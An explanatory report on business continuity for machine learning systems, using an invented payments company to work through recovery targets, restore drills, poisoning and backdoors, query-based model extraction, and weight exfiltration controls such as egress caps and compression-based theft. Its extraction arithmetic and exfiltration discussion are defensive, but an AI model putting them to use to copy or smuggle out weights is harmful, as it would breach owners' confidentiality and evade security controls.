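# Business continuity for machine learning systems: protecting against model theft and service degradation

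## What business continuity means for a machine learning system

Business continuity is the work an organisation does in advance to keep its essential activities going during a disruption and return to normal afterwards. The organisation sets this out in a business continuity plan. Disaster recovery is the technical part of the work, which involves restoring systems and data after they fail or are damaged. A bank that loses its main data centre needs both, because branch staff have to keep serving customers, perhaps on paper, while engineers restore the computers.

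The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "disaster recovery plan" only for major, usually physical disruptions that force a move to another site. People who write about AI security use the term more loosely, for recovery from an attack as well as from a fire.

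Planners set two recovery targets, both measured in time. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest a service may stay down or below its minimum level. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent work the organisation can accept losing. A shop that copies its order database every night could lose up to a day of orders, so the shortest RPO it can promise is 24 hours. A machine learning model loses recent learning, so its RPO limits how old the restored version may be.

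Machine learning systems are programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They filter email, flag suspicious payments and answer customers, so continuity plans now have to cover them. They also face threats that other software mostly does not. A rival can copy a system by asking it questions, and an attacker can corrupt one without breaking into the computer it runs on.

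### Microsoft's continuity control

In December 2021, Microsoft released a framework for assessing the security risks of AI systems. Of 28 businesses it had surveyed, 25 reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The announcement, *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), argued that current software security practice still applied to AI and that overworked security teams did not need a wholly new process. Microsoft therefore adapted ISO 27001:2013, an international standard for managing information security, and mapped its controls onto the stages of building an AI system, from collecting data to responding to threats. ISO 27001 was updated in 2022, and ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European baseline standard for AI security, cites the newer edition. An organisation that works to that edition may have to redo part of Microsoft's mapping.

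Business continuity and disaster recovery is the last of the framework's eight categories. Microsoft says it covers degraded service, the loss of intellectual property through model stealing, and other weaknesses specific to AI. Its only control is that an organisation should make sure it can repair and recover its machine learning systems after an incident. Microsoft warns that without this ability, incidents can do lasting harm to critical systems.

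Under the control's guidance, the organisation should identify its critical AI assets and keep an inventory of them. It should write a business continuity plan or disaster recovery process that covers attacks on AI systems. It should also rank the risks of losing critical AI systems to such attacks, for which Microsoft suggests severity ratings from critical to informational, and regularly test its continuity arrangements for those systems.

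The guidance contains only these four items and gives little detail. Microsoft says it is non-prescriptive because the details depend on the platform, the type of data and the choice of algorithm, and it tells organisations with no security programme to set one up before starting the assessment. A bigger gap is that none of the four items specifically addresses theft, although the description of the category lists theft first. An inventory, a plan, a ranking and a test would be equally suitable for a payroll database. Their contents for a model need to reflect what the system is made of and how each part can fail.

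### The parts of the system

Training data is the collection of examples from which a model learns, such as emails labeled as spam or not spam, or a large body of text. Code cleans the data, runs the training, and passes live requests to the finished model. During training, the program repeatedly has the model make a prediction, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The final numbers are the weights. They are usually stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has those files can usually run the model.

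Serving computers load the weights and compute answers. Users reach them through an interface, often an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests, called queries, to another.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires the inventory to cover assets and how they depend on one another. These dependencies matter because if engineers restore last month's weights alongside this month's code for preparing inputs, the model may load without errors but produce nonsense.

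Many organisations hold only some of these parts. A company that rents a language model over an API has its own code, instructions to the model and perhaps data, while the provider keeps the weights and the serving computers. The company cannot back up the weights, so its plan has to rely on its contract and on substitutes. A company that trained its own model also has to plan how to protect and restore the model.

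### What an organisation can get back

Security specialists classify harm by whether it affects availability, integrity or confidentiality, and Microsoft names all three in its warning about persistent harm. Swanson and colleagues define availability as timely and reliable access to information, integrity as protection against improper change or destruction, and confidentiality as letting only authorised people see the information. A machine learning system can lose any of the three, and its chances of recovery differ greatly depending on which it loses.

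When a service goes down, an organisation can restore availability by restarting the servers, adding capacity or switching to a substitute. The outage may have been expensive, but users get back what they had before.

A corrupted model has lost its integrity. The organisation can replace it with an earlier version if a clean one exists and somebody can identify it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft for NIST by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), describes several levels of recovery. In the simplest cases, the organisation restores data from a backup, updates some software or changes credentials. In harder cases it goes back to an older version of the system, and in the hardest it retrains the model completely.

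Model theft is a loss of confidentiality that nobody can reverse. A company can disable a leaked password by changing it, but retraining a stolen model does not affect the thief's copy. Microsoft's promise of recovery is therefore poorly suited to this loss. Older contingency planning did not face this problem, because Swanson and colleagues tied their strategies to availability. Useful measures against theft come before or during it. They make copying hard, detect it early, and limit how much a thief gets and what the copy can be used for.

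The damage can also go beyond lost sales. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, another Microsoft document, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) point out that someone with a copy of a model can develop attacks against the original entirely offline. If the model filters spam or malware, the thief can try different disguises on the copy until one gets through, and the owner sees none of the attempts. The theft can therefore cause the filter to fail months later.

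### Copying the weights and copying the behaviour

A thief who copies a model's weights gets an exact duplicate of the model. This requires breaking into the systems that store the weights, or already having access. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the pipelines that build and run models, describes research by IBM's X-Force security team on commercial platforms that included Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI. An attacker with valid credentials could steal models and training data from these platforms, and tamper with the training data.

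Model extraction needs no break-in. The extractor sends queries, as any customer might, and learns from the answers. A small case shows how answers alone can be enough. Suppose a model takes *n* numbers about an email, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* that the email is spam. If it uses the standard logistic formula for the conversion, then

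ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The extractor chooses the *x* values and the API returns *p*, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant. There are *n* + 1 unknowns, so *n* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. If the API returns the probability at full precision, the extractor can recover a model with 20 inputs in 21 queries. Marshall and colleagues list this method as equation solving.

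Large models have too many weights, in too complex an arrangement, for anyone to solve for them directly. The extractor instead collects many of the model's answers and trains a new model to imitate them. This imitation, called a surrogate, may be worse than the original in places and still be good enough to sell or to use in an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines model extraction as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. Marshall and colleagues, by contrast, define model stealing by function, meaning that the new model does what the old one did. The functional definition is more useful for continuity planning because a good imitation hurts the owner even if its internals differ from the original's.

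Developers also routinely train one model on another's outputs to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, a technique called distillation. It becomes extraction when someone does this to another party's model without permission. *Towards Secure MLOps* repeats the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model partly by sending unauthorised distillation queries to OpenAI's models, and more distillation campaigns became public in 2026. Because the technique is the same in both cases, an owner monitoring traffic has to judge users' purpose from their patterns of use.

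### When the service gets worse

Services degrade more often than they fail completely, and the remedy depends on the cause. A familiar cause is overload, which happens when more requests arrive than the serving computers can handle, or when requests take unusually long to compute. Overload can result from popularity or from a deliberate attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which cancel out the benefit of hardware optimisations, increasing computing time and energy use. The owner can respond by adding capacity or limiting what each user may send.

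When a provider is unavailable, the customer can do much less about it. Swanson and colleagues noted in 2010 that an organisation may not control critical resources such as electric power or telecommunications, and may be unable to ensure that they are available. A rented model is now one of these resources. The customer cannot repair the provider's servers, so it needs something else to switch to, or a way of working without the model for a while.

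The remaining cause is a model whose answers have got worse, even though it still replies promptly and monitoring shows no faults. Marshall and colleagues ask reviewers how they would know that outputs were wrong if the system reported no errors. Sometimes the world has changed since the training data was collected, which engineers call drift. A fraud model trained on last year's frauds, for example, misses this year's. Restoring an older version doesn't fix drift, because that version is even more out of date, but it may fix a model that someone has tampered with. Drift and tampering can look alike at first, so a team that rolls back before checking the cause may make things worse.

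### Why ordinary backup is not enough

Poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with the data it learns from. Marshall and colleagues give the example of an attacker who repeatedly submits legitimate antivirus software as malware until a detection model learns to flag it and customers' machines stop using it. In another example, a company collects oil prices from a well-known website for training, and an attacker breaks into the website without attacking the company's own computers.

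A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might poison an image classifier so that it gives any picture with a small white square in the corner a label the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model's performance would suffer and users would grow suspicious. A well-made backdoor therefore doesn't affect everyday accuracy, so the model still passes the usual accuracy tests.

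Ordinary backup relies on damage being noticeable. When a disk fails or a database will not open, the administrator restores last night's copy. A poisoned model still opens and runs, and the backup software copies its poisoned weights exactly. The copy also passes the standard check, which compares cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of a file changes. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody has altered the file since the fingerprint was recorded, but it is no evidence that the file was clean at that time.

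The delay before discovery can also make a company miss its RPO, however often it backs up. Suppose a company backs up its model every night and has set an RPO of 24 hours. Poisoned data enters the training on 1 March, and the company finds out on 30 April. It has 60 nightly copies of a bad model, and its newest clean copy is two months old. Hourly backups would have given it a clean copy less than a day newer. If it deletes backups after 30 days to save on storage, it has no clean copy left and has to retrain the model, for which it also needs clean data.

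Megas and colleagues suggest testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning or drift. This helps with crude damage but less with a backdoor, because testers who do not know the trigger will probably never try it. The UK government also warns developers who use public data that they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. So besides copies, the organisation needs evidence that a particular stored version predates the corruption or escaped it. A version backed by such evidence is called known-good. The UK code requires those who run AI systems to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but it only recommends the harder step of making sure they can restore a known-good state.

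## Ranking models, setting recovery targets and testing the plan

Before an organisation can plan for the loss of a model, it has to know which models it runs, what work stops without each one, and how quickly the losses grow. Continuity planners use a business impact analysis to find this out.

The examples from here on follow an invented payments company that operates in the European Union and depends on three models. A fraud scorer, which the company built and retrains every night, rates each payment's fraud risk. A support assistant answers customers' questions using a language model rented from an outside provider. A document reader extracts names, dates and amounts from invoices and identity documents, and the company sells access to it through its own API. All the company's figures are illustrative.

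### Making the inventory

Financial firms in the EU already have a template for the inventory. *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), governs how they keep their computer systems working. One of its technical standards requires a firm to record each system's unique identifier, location and owner, the business functions it supports, and its RTO and RPO.

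A model also needs entries for its version, its data sources and any outside provider. Microsoft recommends assigning a new version number every time a model is trained and labeling whether it is in production or development. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to find the model involved in an incident. Microsoft also recommends keeping a complete copy of the training data and making each model traceable to it. The fraud scorer has 365 new versions a year, so the training program should write these records automatically.

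Some models are easy to miss. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, warns in its 2025 guide to applying DORA to AI (*Orientierungshilfe KI*) that a program planned without AI can become an AI system when it calls an outside model over an API. Asking each department what it uses may not reveal this, so the company should also check its network logs for calls to model providers. BaFin adds that providers sometimes change their models without notice. The support assistant's entry should therefore give the exact model version, if the provider offers one, and how much notice of changes the contract requires.

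### Estimating the loss

Next, the planners ask the people who do the work what happens when each model stops. If the fraud scorer stops, somebody has to decide whether payments wait or go through unchecked. The company lets them through because merchants would leave if payments froze. It expects the extra fraud to cost $40,000 an hour.

The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026) points out that the tolerable outage gets shorter as a company automates more of a process with a model, because staff can take over less of it manually. If the payments company moves half its support staff to other jobs, it should recalculate the assistant's RTO even though the assistant has not changed.

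Ranking models by severity label is quicker, but the labels do not separate the company's three models very well. Microsoft suggests rating a model critical if it handles data covered by compliance rules, such as those for payment cards, or if compromising it would badly damage the business. All three models may handle customers' payment details, so all three could be critical. Microsoft also lists sensitive personal data under both "critical" and "high". Estimates of loss over time are a better basis for deciding which model to repair first.

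### Setting the recovery targets

If an outage costs the same amount every hour, the RTO is the tolerable loss divided by the hourly cost. The company is willing to lose 60,000 dollars in one fraud scorer outage:

RTO = 60,000 / 40,000 = 1.5 hours

The 90 minutes start when the scorer fails, whether or not anyone has noticed. They have to cover detecting the fault, deciding what to do, restoring the model and checking it.

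The company can buy time with a fallback. Suppose it writes simple rules, such as holding large payments to new recipients, that cut the loss to 10,000 dollars an hour. If the rules take over at once, the RTO rises to 60,000 / 10,000 = 6 hours. A slower switch uses up part of the tolerable loss at the higher rate. If switching takes *s* hours, the total time available is

*T* = *s* + (60,000 − 40,000*s*) / 10,000

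With a 15-minute switch, *T* is 5.25 hours. With a one-hour switch it is 3 hours, and a 90-minute switch gains nothing.

Dividing the acceptable loss by the hourly cost works only when the hourly cost is constant. When the support assistant fails, staff can handle the first questions, but then a queue builds up and the hourly cost rises. Suppose the first hour costs 1,000 dollars and each later hour costs 1,000 more than the one before. After five hours the total is 15,000 dollars. If that is the most the company will accept, the assistant's RTO is five hours.

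Each model also needs a minimum acceptable quality, because a service that responds quickly with bad answers has not recovered. The company decides that the fraud scorer must catch at least 80% of fraud by value while wrongly blocking no more than 1% of legitimate payments. The simple rules catch less than 80%, so time spent using them still counts towards the recovery time. If a fallback met the minimum, the service would count as recovered once the fallback was running.

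The minimum quality also helps to set the RPO. The company can run old versions of the fraud scorer on later payments whose outcomes it already knows. If a seven-day-old version catches 83% of the fraud and a 14-day-old one catches 78%, an RPO of seven days is reasonable. Customers may take weeks to report a fraud, so the test has to use payments from a few months back. If poisoning leaves no clean version from the last seven days, the company will have to retrain the scorer to get back above the minimum.

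For theft, the company should set a time to containment instead of an RTO, because the service keeps running while someone copies the model. This is the longest that copying may continue before somebody stops it. For the document reader, the company can work out the limit from the number of answers a thief needs. Suppose training a useful surrogate takes 200,000 answers and each account can get 5,000 an hour. One account would need 40 hours, but ten accounts working together would need four. The company therefore has to stop a coordinated campaign of that size less than four hours after the first query, not the first alert.

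| Illustrative target | Fraud scorer | Support assistant | Document reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 1.5 hours, or up to 6 with rules | 5 hours | 4 hours, from customer contracts |
| RPO | 7 days | 1 day, for the company's own instructions and help articles | 90 days, because documents change slowly |
| Minimum quality | Catches 80% of fraud by value, wrongly blocks at most 1% of honest payments | Answers 90% of a fixed set of common questions correctly | Reads 97% of fields correctly |
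| Time to containment | Of little use: a thief could copy the small weights file in seconds | Up to the provider, which holds the weights | Under 4 hours |

### Which attacks to plan for first

Microsoft offers an example matrix for ranking attacks on AI systems. Besides extraction and poisoning, it covers evasion (disguising an input so that the model misjudges it), inference (including working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and inversion (reconstructing private data from a model's answers). Microsoft also rates exploitability, giving it the same rating as likelihood for every attack.

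| Attack | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | High | Low |
| Inversion | High | Medium |
| Evasion | Medium | High |
| Inference | Medium | Medium |
| Extraction | Low | High |

Microsoft describes this as a basic matrix to start from, and suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and people who test AI systems by attacking them draw up their own together. The payments company would have to change several ratings. A low impact rating for extraction may suit a model that a firm uses only internally, because a copy takes no customers away. But customers pay for access to the document reader, and a rival with a good surrogate could undercut the price, so the impact is high. The likelihood is also high, since anyone can open an account.

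Outsiders can see which payments succeed but cannot query the fraud scorer directly, so extraction is less likely. Its impact is probably more than low, though, because criminals could use a copy to rehearse frauds offline. Poisoning is more likely than Microsoft's "low" rating suggests, because the scorer learns every night from recent payments and criminals make some of those payments.

The matrix covers only attacks. The most likely problem for the support assistant is that its provider has an outage or withdraws the model, so the company needs to add a row for each of these and one for overload.

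The company should also be careful about reducing each row to a single score, because threats with the same score can need different responses. If high counts as 3 and low as 1, multiplying likelihood by impact gives both extraction and poisoning a score of 3 in Microsoft's matrix. But the company needs daily monitoring for frequent extraction attempts, and clean backups and a rehearsed recovery for rare but serious poisoning.

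### Legal duties as of December 2026

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Firms must carry out a business impact analysis that includes their dependence on outside providers, set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, back up their data, and periodically test that they can restore it. They must also test their continuity plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and switches to backup systems in these tests. Some small payment institutions face lighter rules, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024) still requires them to test backup and restoration every year.

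These duties cover computer systems in general. BaFin's guide, which the law firm Jones Day describes as non-binding in *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), explains how they apply to models. It recommends setting recovery targets for AI systems based on how critical they are, and regularly backing up model files and datasets. A firm that runs AI in the cloud should agree on export formats for its models and data before signing a contract, and should periodically store copies independently of the provider. The payments company can store copies of its instructions, help articles and test questions, but not of the rented model's weights.

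Supervisors are also paying more attention to the providers. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). In November 2025, EU supervisors published a list of technology providers critical to finance (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could also come under direct supervision (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). For now, the payments company should not assume a supervisor has checked its provider's recovery plans.

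The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but these do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law under Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

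Article 15 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but backup is not required. Where appropriate, systems must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no recovery times.

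The fraud scorer probably falls outside these rules. The European Union's *Annex III* covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. According to a Mondaq summary of draft guidelines, the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. The company should check again whether the scorer is exempt if it starts using fraud scores to set credit limits. A lender that builds the document reader into a credit-scoring system may ask the company for evidence of robustness.

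### What the NIST and ISO standards add

NIST SP 800-34 (Swanson et al.) distinguishes the recovery time objective (RTO), which is how long a system may be down, from the maximum tolerable downtime, which is how long the business can go without the work the system supports. The RTO has to be shorter because people still have work to do after the system returns. For example, once the fraud scorer is back, the company has to score the payments it let through during the outage and try to recall the suspicious ones. If that takes half an hour and the maximum tolerable downtime is 90 minutes, engineers have an hour to restore the scorer.

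The guide also recommends choosing the exercise according to how much damage a failure would do. A discussion is enough for a low-impact system. Staff should practise recovering a moderate-impact system from backup and rehearse a full move to the alternate site for a high-impact one.

ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity management, covers how an organisation maintains its continuity plans over time. It requires the organisation to identify when the effects of a stoppage become unacceptable, and to set a time for resuming each activity at a minimum acceptable capacity. The organisation must also run exercises, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any failures. An outside body can certify that it meets these requirements. The certificate applies only within a stated scope, so a customer of the document reader should check whether that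 scope includes the reader. A certificate that covers the reader still doesn't prove that the company can restore the model in four hours.

### Exercises that test the plan

In a **tabletop exercise**, the people who would handle an incident talk through a scenario together. It costs little and is useful for exposing confusion about who decides. One scenario for the payments company is a Friday evening on which fraud losses double while every server looks healthy. The group has to decide whether to roll back the scorer without knowing whether the cause is drift or poisoning. Another scenario is the sudden loss of the rented model. Pivot Point Security describes how Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers on 12 June 2026, with roughly 90 minutes' notice, after a US export-control order. Such cases belong in the tests because the European Union's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT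 business continuity plans* (2024) requires financial firms to consider providers' insolvency or failure and, where relevant, political risks in the providers' home countries.

The organiser should record how long each decision took, which questions nobody could answer, and whether the phone numbers in the plan worked. The plan should also have clear triggers. The European Union's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024) requires financial firms to state the conditions for activating and deactivating a recovery plan.

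In a restore drill, engineers rebuild a model from backup on a separate, clean machine, using only what the backup contains. They measure how long this takes, how old the restored version is and how well it performs. They then run it on a fixed set of inputs and compare its answers with those recorded when it was in service. This comparison catches weights restored with the wrong version of the input-processing code.

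Timing each stage shows where to improve. Suppose the company takes 20 minutes to detect a fault in the fraud scorer, 25 to get permission to act, 40 to restore the model and 15 to check it. The total is 100 minutes, ten more than the RTO. Letting the engineer on duty approve the restoration might save more time than faster storage would, and cost nothing.

In a **live cutover**, the company moves real requests to the fallback, runs on it for a while and then moves them back. EU rules require financial firms' tests to show that critical or important functions can run on the backup for a sufficient period and that normal operations can resume. The company should measure how long each switch takes, how many requests fail, how fast the fallback answers under full load, and how much extra work falls to staff.

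A live cutover can hurt customers and cost money. Running the fraud rules on all payments for two hours would cost the company about 20,000 dollars, while a test on a tenth of payments would cost about 2,000. The company could also send copies of live payments to the rules and ignore their decisions. That would safely test the rules' speed and accuracy, but not the switch itself or the staff's ability to cope. It makes sense to start with copied requests, then agree on the losses that would end a live test before moving a small share of real requests at a quiet hour.

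Theft needs its own drill, because restoring a model or switching to another does not test containment. A colleague could open several ordinary accounts and try to copy the document reader without warning the monitoring team. The company would measure the time from the first query until the accounts are blocked, and the number of answers collected by then. Fewer than 200,000 answers would meet the target, if the estimate of how many a thief needs is right.

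### Evidence of readiness

A reviewer, such as an auditor, a supervisor or a large customer, should ask for the records behind the plan. The inventory should include the date of its last update and the name of an owner who still works at the company. Each target should come with the loss estimate used to set it and the name of the manager who accepted it. A round figure such as "four hours" with no calculation may be a guess.

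Test records should give the scenario, the start and finish times, the version restored and the results against each target. Financial firms must also document any deficiencies, address them and report them to senior management. The reviewer should check that someone fixed each fault and reran the part of the test that failed. A long run of perfect results deserves suspicion, because the EU's rules call for tests that challenge the plan's assumptions, and such tests usually reveal problems.

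Drill results for the fraud scorer go out of date quickly. A yearly drill tests one version out of 365, and the code around the model may have changed many times since. The company could automate a smaller restore test every week and keep the full drill yearly. A reviewer who wants stronger evidence can pick a stored version at random and ask the engineers to restore it that day.

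## Stopping copies of the model's weights from leaving

Nobody can take back stolen weights, so the owner has to keep them from leaving, or at least slow a thief enough to detect the theft before it is complete. This is hard because the weights exist in several places, and people and programs need to read them every day.

### Where a thief can find the weights

The payments company keeps every night's version of the fraud scorer in cloud storage, and a recent backup is as useful to a thief as the original. The training platform holds the weights during training, along with checkpoints, which are states saved partway through. The serving machines hold the weights in memory in usable form, so anyone who takes control of one can read them.

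A single staff account may give access to all of these. In the IBM X-Force research described earlier, valid credentials were enough to steal models from commercial machine learning platforms. The platform cannot distinguish an engineer from a thief using the engineer's access key, so measures that block people without credentials do little once a key leaks.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals first took billing information and secrets, the digital keys that let people or programs into other systems. Later that month, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider hosting them, and got datasets and other AI-related data.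 The software company Notion then announced that the breaches had affected some of its own customers, who probably had no contract with Fireworks.

### Insider cases in 2026

The clearest recent conviction for theft from an AI developer involved documents. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that he took thousands of pages about Google's AI technology. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. That averages about six pages a day, which is hard to spot in an engineer's ordinary work.

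In August the judge threw out part of Ding's conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended his actions to benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026), but the seven trade secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

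In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, a charge that remains unproven. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights. That is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because copying leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

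### Controlling who can read the weights

The cheapest control is to keep fewer copies. Suppose the payments company searches its systems and finds the document reader's weights in eleven places, including four laptops and a test server that nobody has used for months. It deletes seven copies. It also finds that 14 people can read the file. Most of them only need to run the model, so the company lets them send it queries and limits file access to three engineers and the serving program's account. That account can read only the current version.

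The company then requires two people to approve copying the weights to any new place, so that one dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen password, cannot make a copy alone. But getting permission to restore the fraud scorer, which has an RTO of 90 minutes, already takes 25 minutes, and finding a second approver on a Saturday night could make the company miss that target by a long way. The company therefore pre-approves restoring stored versions to the usual serving machines and keeps the two-person rule for copies to anywhere else.

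Encryption protects the stored file. The company keeps the key in a separate service, under accounts that the storage administrators do not control, so someone who copies the storage gets only scrambled data. Encryption does not stop a thief who controls the serving machine, because that machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. With encryption, no server can load the model while the key service is down, and if the company loses the key, it loses the model too. The key service therefore needs a shorter RTO than the fraud scorer.

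Isolated serving machines are harder to take over because they accept requests only from a gateway, return only answers, and have no other route to the internet. Brown, Rivera and colleagues point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that such machines do one predictable job, which makes unusual traffic easier to recognise. But the computing load varies so much between requests that an intruder's activity could go unnoticed.

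Some people and programs still need to read the file, so the company sets alarms on bulk reads. Normally only the nightly training job and newly started serving machines read the fraud scorer's weights, so the system alerts the engineer on duty if any other account reads the whole file. The scorer is so small that the copy will be complete by then, but the engineer might be able to stop a copy of the much larger document reader. The company should also add up what each account reads over several months, because a daily threshold would probably miss someone who copies as slowly as Ding did.

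The remaining control is an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. It can work even when the thief has valid credentials and sets off no alarm. The most detailed plans for egress limits come from people preparing for attacks by governments.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 Standard

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, introduced a five-level security scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises each level by the attackers it could probably stop.

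| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The people most likely to steal the payments company's model are criminals and its own staff, so SL3 is a reasonable goal. Developers of the most advanced models also have to plan for foreign intelligence services.

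*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the top security level, SL5, would require. A non-profit task force published this preliminary draft in March 2026 after working with security engineers from AI laboratories. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

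Under the draft, the model runs on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, machines that read the weights directly sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. These machines run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and two must approve critical operations on the weights. AI chips store the decryption keys where the rest of the computer cannot read them, and decrypt the weights internally. Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor.

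Hardware also caps the rate at which data can leave each enclave, so an intruder who controls the computers inside cannot send data out any faster, even if undetected. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. The draft gives no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the model's size and the threat, and it lists the thresholds as an open question.

If a model runs on a network with no outside connection, a company cannot sell access to it over the internet. The draft therefore suits models that a laboratory uses internally, for instance to automate its own research. Even then, training one model across several sites may become impractical, because the sites would have to exchange more data than the cap allows.

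### How long a cap delays a thief

A company that serves customers can still adopt the cap without the rest of the standard. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 10¹² bytes. At 10 MB per second,

10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

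At 100 kB per second, the theft takes 10 million seconds, so the owner has about 116 days to notice it. Under the looser cap, a thief could finish over a weekend. The payments company's model sizes in this table are illustrative.

| Weights | Time at 10 MB per second | Time at 100 kB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorer, 5 MB | 0.5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Document reader, 8 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
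| Trillion-parameter model, 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| The same model compressed fourfold, 250 GB | 7 hours | 29 days |

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the answers that have to leave. The fraud scorer's weights are far too small for this. Ding's 2,000 pages would have left in about a minute as plain text, so a cap designed to protect weights does little to protect documents.

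The cap also has to leave enough bandwidth to serve customers. If an average answer is 2 kB, 100 kB per second allows 50 answers a second, or more than four million a day. A large provider needs more than that, but adding capped machines also makes theft faster, because an intruder who controls ten of them can take a tenth of the weights from each. The time needed to steal the weights therefore depends on the combined rate of all the machines an intruder could reach.

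Shorter answers would allow a lower cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressed them, which reduced the data to about 3% of the original. In another test, a weak model asked a strong one ten yes-or-no questions and revised its answer after each reply. With only ten bits from the strong model, the weak model corrected between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and the strong model could solve, depending on the benchmark. Much of this improvement came from the weak model reconsidering its answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% with the strong model's replies and 19% when it answered its own questions.

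### Compression makes size a weaker barrier

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Engineers who compress a model for normal use must keep it running quickly, which limits how small they can make it. A thief can compress the model much further, then repair the damage on other computers.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an openly available language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest matches from a table of typical values, then did the same for the errors that remained. The compressed version used 1.15 bits per parameter instead of 16, making it about 14 times smaller. After decompressing the weights, they retrained the model on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights scored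 25.6% after the same retraining, about the same as guessing, so the original model's knowledge had survived in the compressed weights.

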